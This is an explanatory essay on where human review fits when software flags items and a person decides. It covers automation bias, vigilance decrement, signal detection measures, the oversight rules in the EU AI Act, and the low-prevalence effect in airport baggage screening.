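# Where to place human review when AI searches and flags and a person decides

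## When a machine searches and a person decides

Many organisations divide the work of checking between a machine and a person. The machine searches a large collection of material, such as luggage X-rays, mammograms or fingerprint files, and flags whatever looks wrong or relevant. A person then examines the flagged items and makes the final decision. This arrangement is older than modern AI, since control-room staff worked with automatic alarms decades ago. It appeals because no one has time to look at everything, and few people want a machine to decide alone about a tumour or an arrest.

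Almost everyone has used a system like this in a word processor's spelling checker. The program underlines words missing from its dictionary, and the writer decides whether to correct each one. Suppose a medical secretary types "now known allergies" where the doctor dictated "no known allergies". All three words are in the dictionary, so the program underlines nothing. A secretary who reads the whole letter will probably catch the mistake, but one who has learned to check only the underlined words will miss it and send out a letter with a more serious error than any misspelling the program caught.

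The underline is a flag, a machine's signal that an item needs a person's attention. The secretary is the reviewer, the person who makes the final decision on an item. "Now known allergies" is a miss, a real problem that the machine, the reviewer or the whole system lets through. A false alarm is a harmless item that the machine flags or the reviewer rejects, such as an underlined surname. Prevalence is the share of items that contain a problem, and it is often very low. For example, most suitcases hold no weapon.

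### Four stages of a task

"Automated" is vague, because a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest alone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes a framework for deciding which parts to automate and how far. It has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. In a hospital, for example, a monitor may detect an abnormal heartbeat, a program may combine it with other symptoms into a likely diagnosis, the same program may recommend a drug, and a pump may deliver it.

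Each stage also has levels of automation. At a low level of the choosing stage, the machine offers the doctor several options. At a higher level, it picks one and goes ahead unless the doctor objects, and at the highest level it acts without asking. The stages are fairly independent, so a fully automatic diagnosis can lead to a treatment that the doctor picks unaided.

In a search-and-flag system, the machine does most of the gathering and analysing, and the person makes the choice. That choice depends on the information that reaches the person, so the level of automation at the gathering stage matters a great deal. A spelling checker highlights some words but leaves the rest on the screen for anyone to read. Fraud software that sends only suspicious payments to an investigator hides all the others, so the investigator chooses among payments the software has already chosen. Parasuraman and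 his co-authors warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and the investigator's job is a clear example.

### Where the person can stand

In flagged-only review, the person comes after the machine and sees only what it flagged, like the fraud investigator. In full review with flags, the person works beside the machine and sees every item, with the flags shown from the start, like the careful secretary who reads the whole letter with the underlines visible.

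In person-first review, the reviewer judges an item before seeing the machine's output and may then revise that judgment. A writer does this by proofreading a letter before turning on the spelling checker. Routing by confidence lets the machine decide the cases where its confidence is high and sends the rest to a person. For example, postal sorting machines read most addresses and pass envelopes with illegible ones to a clerk.

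The person's task differs across these arrangements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways human oversight can reduce harm. In handover, a person takes over when the machine fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person corrects the machine when it is wrong and trusts it when it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either alone. Researchers also call this result complementarity. Routing by confidence relies mostly on handover. Flagged-only review relies on error detection, but the reviewer can catch only the machine's false alarms, not its misses.

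### How reviewers come to miss things

Automation complacency is reduced checking of a machine that has usually been right. The word suggests laziness, which is a little unfair. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010)

A review of the experimental literature found that automation complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Up to a point, it is sensible for a busy person to spend less time on the part that rarely goes wrong.

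Automation bias means following a machine's output instead of searching or judging for oneself. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) describes the usual two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice despite contrary evidence, as when the secretary accepts the program's "correction" of a drug name missing from its dictionary. An omission error is failing to act because no alert came, which is how "now known allergies" gets sent out in the post.

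Researchers distinguish complacency from automation bias in different ways. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice, so they would call the allergy slip complacency. The usages are fairly compatible if complacency means reduced checking and automation bias means the reliance on the machine that produces both kinds of error.

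People also miss things when working without a machine. They become less likely to detect rare signals the longer they watch, and laboratory studies have measured this vigilance decrement since the early days of radar. Gaube and her co-authors count it among the persistent limits on oversight, which often involves long stretches of passive monitoring.

The last loss, that of search cues, is easier to overlook. By searching, a person learns an item's surroundings, how common problems are, and what nobody has looked at yet. A secretary who reads the whole letter knows that the patient has a history of reactions to penicillin, which makes the error in "now known allergies" easy to notice. A secretary who sees only a list of underlined words lacks that context. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for such evidence, and they name three conditions for success: the cues must be available,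 and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Under flagged-only review, a fault that the machine never flagged fails the first condition. A tired reader who misses the fault in full review fails the second, and a reviewer who sees a correct flag but dismisses it fails the third.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer may let more faults through because their sensitivity (the ability to tell good from bad) has fallen, or because their criterion (how readily they say "bad") has changed. These problems have different remedies. If a smoke alarm goes off for toast as well as for fires, raising its threshold changes the criterion, which stops the toast alarms but also delays the warning in a real fire. Fitting a better sensor that can distinguish toast from a real fire improves sensitivity.

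Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that supplies both terms, pictures each item as giving an impression of badness somewhere along a scale. Sound items cluster towards the low end and faulty ones towards the high end, in two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the curves, and the criterion is the point on the scale beyond which the judge says "bad". If the curves have the same width, the distance is

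d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where the hit rate is the share of faulty items called bad, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items called bad, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A machine that flags 90% of faulty items and 5% of sound ones has a d′ of about 2.9. Loosen its criterion until it flags 95% of the faulty items, and it will flag 10% of the sound ones, with d′ unchanged. The machine has become no better at its job and now makes a different mix of errors. Which mix is preferable depends on what each error costs and on how many flags a reviewer can handle.

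Medical papers use "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate alone. The loosened machine would be more sensitive in that sense, but not in the sense used in signal detection theory.

### Ten thousand items

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 items are faulty, a prevalence of 1%. The machine flags 90 of the faulty items and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. It is a good machine, but only about 15% of its 585 flags are correct, because 5% of the sound items is many more than 90% of the faulty ones.

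Under flagged-only review, a reviewer who confirms 90% of the real flags catches 81 faults. The other 19 get through, ten because the machine never flagged them and nine because the reviewer cleared them. A machine that rejected every flagged item on its own would have stopped 90 faults. The reviewer can at best match that number, because a person who sees only flagged items can remove flags but not add them. The benefit of review is fewer false alarms. A reviewer who correctly clears nine in ten of the sound flagged items reduces false alarms from 495 to about 50.

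The reviewer could also read the 9,415 items without a flag, which contain ten faults, or roughly one in every 940 items. If the reviewer finds 70% of these faults, the total found rises to 88. If trust in the machine lowers that rate to 30%, the total is 84.

Finding the extra three to seven faults takes much more work. A reviewer finds about one fault for every seven flagged items, but only one for every 1,345 unflagged items if alert, and one for roughly every 3,100 if not. Reading everything is worthwhile only where missing one fault is worse than having to examine that many unflagged items. This is surely true of a bomb in a suitcase, but not of a typing error in an office memo.

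Person-first review takes slightly more work still, with 10,000 first judgements and then a second look at the 585 flagged items. At the same detection rates, the total stays at 88. The advantage is that the reviewer cannot slacken on the unflagged items in particular, because nobody knows which ones they are during the first pass. A reviewer who treats the first pass as a formality, knowing that the machine's answer will follow, loses that advantage.

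When cases are routed by confidence, the reviewer's workload depends on how many the machine rates with low confidence. Suppose it passes 9,000 items as sound and sends the reviewer the other 1,000, made up of the 585 it flagged and the 415 unflagged items with the lowest confidence. If those 415 include eight of the ten unflagged faults and the reviewer finds 70% of the eight, the total number of faults found rises to about 87, for a tenth of the work of full review. If the machine's confidence is no lower for the faults it missed than for other unflagged items, the 415 will contain less than half a fault on average, and reading them will add almost nothing to the total.

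| Arrangement | Items to review | Faults caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, finding 70% | 10,000 | 70 |
| Flagged-only review | 585 | 81 |
| Full review with flags, reviewer alert | 10,000 | 88 |
| Full review with flags, reviewer too trusting | 10,000 | 84 |
| Person-first review | 10,000, plus 585 second looks | 88 |
| Routing by confidence, doubts well placed | 1,000 | about 87 |
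| Routing by confidence, doubts no guide | 1,000 | about 81 |

At least two assumptions in this arithmetic favor full review. It assumes that a reviewer finds 70% of the faults the machine missed, though people may well find those faults hard to spot too. It also assumes that the reviewer's 90% success rate on flagged items stays the same, no matter how many thousands of sound items that person has just read.

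### What the law asks for

Laws often require a human decision. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, and that the systems be supplied to users in a form that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias (current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of high-risk uses that includes remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

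Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest demand. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Article 14 also leaves open whether an overseer must ever check what the machine did not flag, a check that makes the difference between 81 faults and 88 in the example above.

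Green's more basic objection is that such rules depend on an ability to oversee that people often lack. Of the 41 policies on government algorithms Green surveyed, twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Most of the research Green reviews suggests that people cannot reliably do what any of the three approaches requires. The policies also do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security and letting them shift blame for a bad algorithm onto the employee who approved its output. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that organisations bring in AI to overcome the imperfections of human experts and then appoint the same experts to supervise it.

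But the same paper also cites cases in which operators did identify a machine's errors, and Green reports one from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many mistakes made by a risk-scoring tool. Green proposes keeping the person but reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show in writing that its planned form of oversight works, and then win public approval for that justification.

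## Laboratory studies of people watching automated systems

Green demands proof that oversight works, which requires measurements that psychologists have been taking since the Second World War. British aircrews were then patrolling the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. On each long flight, an observer watched a radar screen for the small blip of a U-boat. The observers were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

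### Mackworth's clock

In experiments published from 1948, Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simple dial. Its pointer moved in regular steps, like the second hand of a clock, and occasionally took a double step. The volunteer's only job for two hours was to report the double steps. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

Later experimenters found the same vigilance decrement in many other tasks. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. People reviewing the work of coding agents show a similar decline over a session.

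The starting detection rate matters as well as its later decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reproduces curves from three laboratories where about 30 signals appeared an hour. Watchers detected between 67% and 85% of signals at first and between just over 50% and 75% by the end, so even fresh watchers missed at least one in seven. Detection is worse when signals are rarer, a problem familiar to airport baggage screeners, but people who first practise with frequent signals continue to do better after signals become rare.

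Mackworth also tested remedies for the decline. A half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, and feedback on performance each reduced or removed it. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

### Exhaustion or boredom

For decades, researchers have debated two explanations for the decline. One is that watching is hard work, because each look at the dial uses some of a limited supply of mental effort, which has no time to recover during continuous watching. The other is that watching is so dull that alertness falls and the mind wanders.

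Much of the evidence for exhaustion concerns pace. In a typical experiment, the watcher sees a stream of dim flashes and has to pick out the occasional brighter one. A faster stream, say 30 flashes a minute instead of 5, lowers detection and makes it decline more steeply over time, even when the share of bright flashes stays the same. People can rest briefly between flashes that come at fixed intervals, and performance got worse when Scerbo and colleagues removed those rests by making the timing unpredictable. When Fisk and Schneider instead gave people several hundred practice trials, until spotting the signal took very little effort, the decline disappeared.

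The evidence for the boredom theory comes from complicated tasks that people did surprisingly steadily. Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours. The volunteers missed many signals throughout, but their performance declined little or not at all, which is hard to explain by exhaustion. But when Jerison asked people to watch three displays, they got worse from the first signal onward, which is hard to explain by boredom. Loeb and colleagues found that a little extra mental work helps, but more than a little brings the decline back.

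Mackworth's remedies do not settle which explanation is right. A half-hour break helped, which fits the exhaustion theory, but so did a telephone call, which is hardly restful. Both explanations are probably partly right, in proportions that depend on the task. For someone working through a queue of flags, this makes the pace of the queue a concern as well as its length, and it suggests that a change of activity may partly substitute for a rest.

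### What declines

The decline may come from lower sensitivity or from a stricter criterion, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* attributes more of it to the criterion. In many experiments people became more reluctant to say "signal" as the session went on, perhaps because they were learning how rare signals were. Sensitivity seemed to fall only in very demanding tasks, with faint signals, a fast pace or a load on memory.

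Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the decline since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion and Jane Mackworth and Taylor attributed it to falling sensitivity. The 2025 review adds a third possibility, that the watcher isn't attending at all for part of the time.

Inattention is hard to tell from lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion. A watcher with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.9. If this person daydreams half the time and reports nothing while doing so, the hit rate drops to 45% and the false-alarm rate to 2.5%. The formula then gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a stricter criterion, although neither changed while the person was looking. A manager who took these figures at face value might buy a clearer display or offer a bonus for catches instead of giving the watcher the break they needed.

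### Watching a machine that watches

In many workplaces a machine now does the kind of watching Mackworth studied, and a person monitors the machine. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on this kind of monitoring in two experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a detailed description of what appears to be the first experiment.

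Twenty-four adults did three jobs on a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the main ones at a set level, and supervised four gauges that software monitored. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges drifted away from its normal position. Usually the software detected the fault, a red light came on, and the pointer returned to its normal position within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and only the pointer's position showed that something was wrong. The person had ten seconds to notice the fault and press the right key.

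The experimenters told all participants that the software was not completely reliable and that catching its misses was their responsibility, but also asked them to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks. Most people who supervise a machine on top of their other work are in roughly the same position.

For one group, the software's reliability never changed. Half of these people had a version that caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5%), and half had one that caught 9 (56.25%). For the other group, reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Over the whole experiment, the software's average reliability was the same in both groups.

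In the first ten-minute block, the two groups did about equally well. From the second block onward, the people with changeable software caught significantly more of the faults it missed, and after the fourth block they were catching over 80% of them. The detection rate of the people with steady software stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the software off, so participants had to find every fault themselves. The steady-software group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

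The two groups did equally well with the joystick and the fuel, so the changeable group did not gain this advantage by neglecting those tasks. The groups had also been equally good at the gauges when they did them by hand.

In the other experiment in the 1993 paper, people had only the gauges to watch. They caught the software's misses very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or varied. They did better than Mackworth's volunteers, who also had just one job, perhaps because the signals lasted longer. A drifting pointer stayed out of place for ten seconds, whereas Mackworth's double step was over at once, and people catch more signals the longer they last, up to about four seconds. A fault that stays visible is fairly easy to catch, and people missed it only when they had other tasks to do.

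### Why people watch a steady machine worst

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted their result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. People form an attitude to a device when they first meet it, and the attitude hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. Routine, repetition and very high or very low workload all encourage this. People soon form a fixed view of software that performs identically in every block, but not of software whose performance keeps changing.

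A simpler explanation is that people adjust their checking to recent experience. Someone who has just seen the software perform badly for ten minutes has a fresh reason to look at the gauges, which someone using steady software never gets. The data do not distinguish the two explanations very well.

The results fit less well with a third idea, that people learn how often a machine fails and check it accordingly. If they did, participants whose software missed seven faults in every block should have watched it much more closely than those whose software missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between them, which they called somewhat surprising. But the study had only two dozen people, split into four groups, so it is weak evidence that the level of reliability makes no difference.

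The practical worry is about systems much more reliable than these. Even the better version missed two faults every ten minutes, which gave its supervisor some practice at catching them, but a fraud filter or a luggage scanner may go for days between misses. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even with software that was 99% reliable or better, though they did not test software that reliable.

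Handing a task back to people now and then breaks the routine without making good software worse every ten minutes, which no employer would do. A separate experiment in the 1992 report tested this with another 24 people. They did all three jobs by hand for ten minutes, then with one of them automated, then by hand again, four times over. Returning to manual control had no lasting ill effect, but people supervised poorly while a task was automated. The experimenters had planted occasional odd behaviour in the automated task, and people later reported noticing 50% of it in the tracking task, 40% in the gauges and 25% in the fuel system. These figures depend on memory as well as attention, because people reported only after a block had ended.

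### Missed events and wrong advice

The experiments described so far compare people watching different machines. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether people would do better with no machine at all, by comparing volunteers with and without a computer aid in a simulated flight task. The abstract reports that those without the aid outperformed those with it. The fuller figures in a NASA report, Skitka's *Automation*, suggest that this summary is too simple.

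Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told the students who had the aid that it could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and the map were always right, so they knew which to believe when the aid disagreed with them.

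People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or about 41%, while people without it missed 0.18, or 3%. These omission errors are more than ordinary lapses of attention, because people with no aid to wait for hardly ever made them.

The wrong instructions hurt performance even more. On average, people followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though instruments they knew to be perfect contradicted them. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none. The table gives the average number of correct responses for each kind of event. The unaided figure for wrong instructions comes from subtracting the other rows from the total.

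| Kind of event | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Users gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and lost about 6 where it was wrong, so they did better overall. At the same rates, the aid would have had to be wrong on nearly one event in five before it did more harm than good. These figures are slightly imprecise because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, as noticing it. They also weight all events equally, but in a hospital or a cockpit, the few events that the machine gets wrong may matter most.

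Users relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that it correctly announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so simple overconfidence doesn't explain these errors. Their tracking was no better than the unaided group's and they found the work just as hard, so they didn't use the attention they saved elsewhere. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for following wrong instructions. However, they answered the questionnaire about this after the flights, so some may have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves.

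Skitka then tried three remedies on 144 more students. Some worked with a co-pilot, who shared the monitoring while doing multiplication problems. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. The third remedy was training. One group learned that they must check the aid's instructions, and another learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them.

None of this reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Only the people who had learned about the errors followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six against 3.84 with ordinary training. Being told to verify, having the co-pilot and seeing the on-screen reminder made no significant difference. This is discouraging for a law that relies on overseers' awareness of automation bias. Awareness helped somewhat with bad advice, which at least gives a person something to check, but it did not help people catch events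 that the machine failed to flag.

### Which stage the machine takes over

In these experiments, the machine either detected and fixed faults or announced them with an instruction. A designer can automate less than that. The main evidence on the effects of this choice is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It is the basis for what Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). The effect is named for the idea that taller trees fall farther.

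Within each experiment, the analysts ranked the versions of a system from least to most automated. They counted a version as more automated if it took over a later stage of the task or worked at a higher level within the same stage. They also ranked the versions by how well people performed with them, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

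With more automation, routine performance tended to be better (average tau of +0.51 over 16 experiments), but performance tended to be worse when the automation broke down and the person had to take over by hand (average of −0.34 over nine). People also tended to lose track of what the system was doing (−0.29).

Six of the experiments compared machines that only gather and analyse information with machines that also select an action. The pattern was much stronger in those six, at +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The analysts' explanation is that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so those who have stopped choosing are poorly prepared to start again in an emergency.

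Only a few of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is less conclusive than it looks. The method is also based on whether a difference was statistically significant, regardless of its size. In most of the 18 experiments, the participants were students.

For search-and-flag systems, the finding is mildly encouraging because the person keeps the choice. It doesn't address the main problem, though, because a single unflagged fault is easier to overlook than a total breakdown. The figure for losing track is more relevant because it includes omission errors like those Skitka measured, but it is also less consistent. Of the 11 experiments behind it, five found that more automation made things worse, four found no effect, and two found an improvement.

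### Nuclear operators and the lumberjack

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that any of this applied to complex real jobs. They tested the prediction with expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator, and did not find the trade-off. They had raised similar doubts in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment* (2018), after reviewing a line of simulator studies that began in 1997. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they ask why design advice still relies on a model that predicts so poorly, and suggest it may be time to abandon levels of automation altogether.

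Wickens and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, accept that the nuclear study found no effect but deny that it was a proper test. The wider dispute is partly about what should count as an automation failure, since in real accidents the machine has seldom simply stopped working. It is also hard to tell whether a study found no effect because there is none or because it was unable to detect one. Bayesian methods would help, because they can directly weigh the evidence in favour of "no effect".

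There is fairly good evidence for the trade-off in studies of students doing unfamiliar tasks. It is still unclear whether it holds for control-room crews, who train for years to deal with failures. The nuclear result is at least a reason not to apply numbers from student volunteers directly to professionals.

### Twelve pilots and a trigger

In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) tested pilots on a division of labour very close to search-and-flag, in which the machine found the target and the pilot decided whether to fire.

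Twelve pilots, with between just under 100 and 5,500 hours of flying experience, used a single-seat simulator. They had to steer along a path drawn on the display, watch a panel of lights and gauges off to one side, and find cubes, spheres and pyramids on the ground and hit each with the right weapon. In the manual trials they did all of this themselves. With partial automation, the computer located and identified each target and the pilot released the weapon. With full automation, the computer also fired, and the pilot had to report afterwards how many targets it had correctly destroyed.

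Steering was best with full automation, next best with partial automation and worst by hand. But pilots responded faster to the lights and gauges when they controlled the trigger (3.28 seconds on average) than when the computer did (3.81 seconds). Hancock suggests that pilots keep their eyes on the middle of the screen when the computer may fire at any moment, but are free to look away when they know nothing will happen without their consent.

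From this and the wider literature, Hancock concludes that people should keep direct control of the most critical parts of a task. That may well be right, but a half-second difference on a side task is weak evidence for it. Neither form of automation changed response times significantly compared with the manual trials, and the pilots reported no difference in workload. The trials lasted four to six minutes, too short for most vigilance decrements to develop, and a target appeared about once a minute, far more often than in real flying.

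The experiment also showed little about targeting performance. The pilots did no targeting under full automation, so there was nothing to compare, and they were nearly perfect in the other trials. Hancock planted one mistake in each automated trial, a wrong weapon chosen for the last target. In the fully automated trials, a pilot's count failed to reflect it only once. But that mistake involved a target the computer had already pointed out. The computer never overlooked a target, so the experiment did not test whether a pilot relieved of searching would have spotted one it missed.

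## Airport baggage screening

Unlike the computer in Hancock's experiment, airport screening software misses some prohibited items. Human screeners do too, and researchers have measured how often.

A screener looks at an X-ray image of each tray of hand luggage and either clears or rejects it. Staff usually search rejected trays by hand. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical time of around six seconds per image. The images use artificial colours, with orange for organic material (which includes most explosives but also food and clothes), blue for metal, and green for anything in between. Most objects are partly transparent to X-rays, so a metal object lying over an organic one may appear green. Screeners may reject a bag because they can see a knife or because the bag is too cluttered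 to rule one out.

Many newer machines draw a red frame around a suspicious object. Software that looks for explosives in hand luggage was already available by 2019. That year, *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues) described airport trials of similar software for guns and knives. The screener still looks at every image, so this is full review with flags.

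*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of bags that contain a real threat well below 1%.

### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave volunteers a mock baggage-screening task and varied how many of the images contained a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in searches for letters, road hazards and skin lesions (*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, 2010) gives a typical miss rate of 30–40% when targets appear in 1–2% of images.

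Part of the explanation is that people stop looking sooner. A screener who hasn't found a knife has to judge when to give up. Wolfe and colleagues found that people answered "nothing here" faster when targets were rare. Donnelly and colleagues review eye-tracking studies showing that people also look at fewer objects.

People also become more reluctant to call a doubtful object a threat, which is a shift in criterion. Wolfe and Van Wert tested whether this happened only because people rushed the answer that was usually right. When they put a target in 98% of the bags, the criterion shifted the other way and people raised more false alarms. But people did not rush their "target present" answers, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2010) in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, so haste alone can't explain the shift.

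Some misses happen when people know a target is there but have already pressed the usual key. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer in a 2007 study, participants caught many of their own mistakes. Allowing corrections works in easy searches, but X-ray images of luggage are harder. When other experimenters used those images, people who could correct themselves still missed rare targets much more often than common ones.

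### A trap in measuring screeners

A stricter criterion can look like better eyesight. The usual formula for sensitivity, d′, assumes that harmless and dangerous items form bell curves of the same width. Threats vary a lot, from an obvious gun to a bomb hidden in a laptop, so their curve is probably wider. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, recommend also reporting a measure that allows for this:

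d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)],

where s is the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the threat curve. Several baggage experiments put s at around 0.6.

Suppose a screener catches 80% of threats and rejects 20% of harmless bags, which gives a d′ of about 1.7. When threats become rare, the screener needs stronger evidence to reject a bag and rejects only 2.5% of harmless ones. If s is 0.6, the hit rate falls to about 57%, but d′ rises to about 2.1, so the screener appears to have improved while missing more than twice the share of threats. The other measure, d<sub>a</sub>, is about 1.6 in both cases.

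Sterchi and colleagues confirmed the problem with 31 professional screeners, who judged some images as usual and others after being told to reject bags more readily. Their d′ fell when they rejected more bags, but d<sub>a</sub> with s set at 0.6 did not change. A second experiment with 124 screeners suggested an s of 0.5.

### Rarity and time on the job

The low-prevalence effect depends on how rare the targets are, while the vigilance decrement, with which it is easily confused, depends on how long someone has been searching. The tasks also differ, because an X-ray image, unlike Mackworth's double step, stays on the screen until the screener moves on (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). A screener who misses a knife has therefore usually had it in view the whole time.

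The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because rest breaks don't make threats more common. American screeners work at the X-ray for at most 30 minutes at a time. In *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, Speed, Silva and colleagues found the origin of that limit unclear and proposed ways to test it.

The two effects may still share a cause. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people's attention drifts more often when there is rarely anything to find. If so, inattention may explain some of the apparent shift in criterion here, as it may in the vigilance studies.

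### Professionals and rare weapons

Even trained screeners miss a larger share of banned items when those items are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested new American officers on five sets of bags. Banned items were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The officers detected a larger share of them in the fourth set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over into the fifth, when the items were rare again.

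A phone game called *Airport Scanner* provides evidence on much rarer items. Players look for 78 kinds of illegal object, 30 of which each appear less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for objects that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players may also have been less familiar with objects they had hardly ever seen, so rarity at the time of the search probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Airport screeners also get little practice at finding rare items, and finding water bottles all day may do little to help them spot a bomb.

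### Planting fictional threats

Psychologists have tried many ways to eliminate the low-prevalence effect, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts. The effect persisted when people had to wait before answering, when they saw half the objects at a time, and when an eye tracker showed them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. Asking people to pick the object most like a target eliminated the effect, but this method produces a suspect in every bag, and the effect came back when people then had to say whether the suspect was a real target.

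One method that worked was to insert a burst of images, half of which contained a target, and tell people after each answer whether they were right. People detected more of the rare targets in the ordinary images around the burst, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that they also raised more false alarms.

Many airports already use threat image projection (TIP), which adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener rejects the bag, a message reveals that the threat was fictional. Each planted threat is a seeded test item, a known problem placed in the reviewer's work to measure detection and keep the reviewer attentive. Under European rules, screeners whose detection rate on these images falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

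Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among badly drawn Ls. A tenth of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. In one block, some students also saw 50 planted Ts scattered among the ordinary displays, with feedback after each. These students found more of the ordinary Ts in that block than in a block without planted Ts, and false alarms stayed rare. For the other students, a concentrated burst of extra displays, half of which contained a T, worked about as well.

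In the second experiment, people looked for a T or an O, and the gain depended on how often the planted items matched the real target. Eye tracking suggested that this was because planting drew people's eyes towards objects that resembled the planted target. It did not make them inspect more objects or change their criterion. Feedback was not essential, so the benefit probably came from the impression that targets were common.

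This evidence supports TIP, with limits. A library full of handguns may help screeners notice handguns but do little to help them notice an unusual bomb. The planting rate was also high, at one target in every six displays, and few airports could slow their queues that much. Having two people screen is an alternative to planting targets, and in the experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over it.

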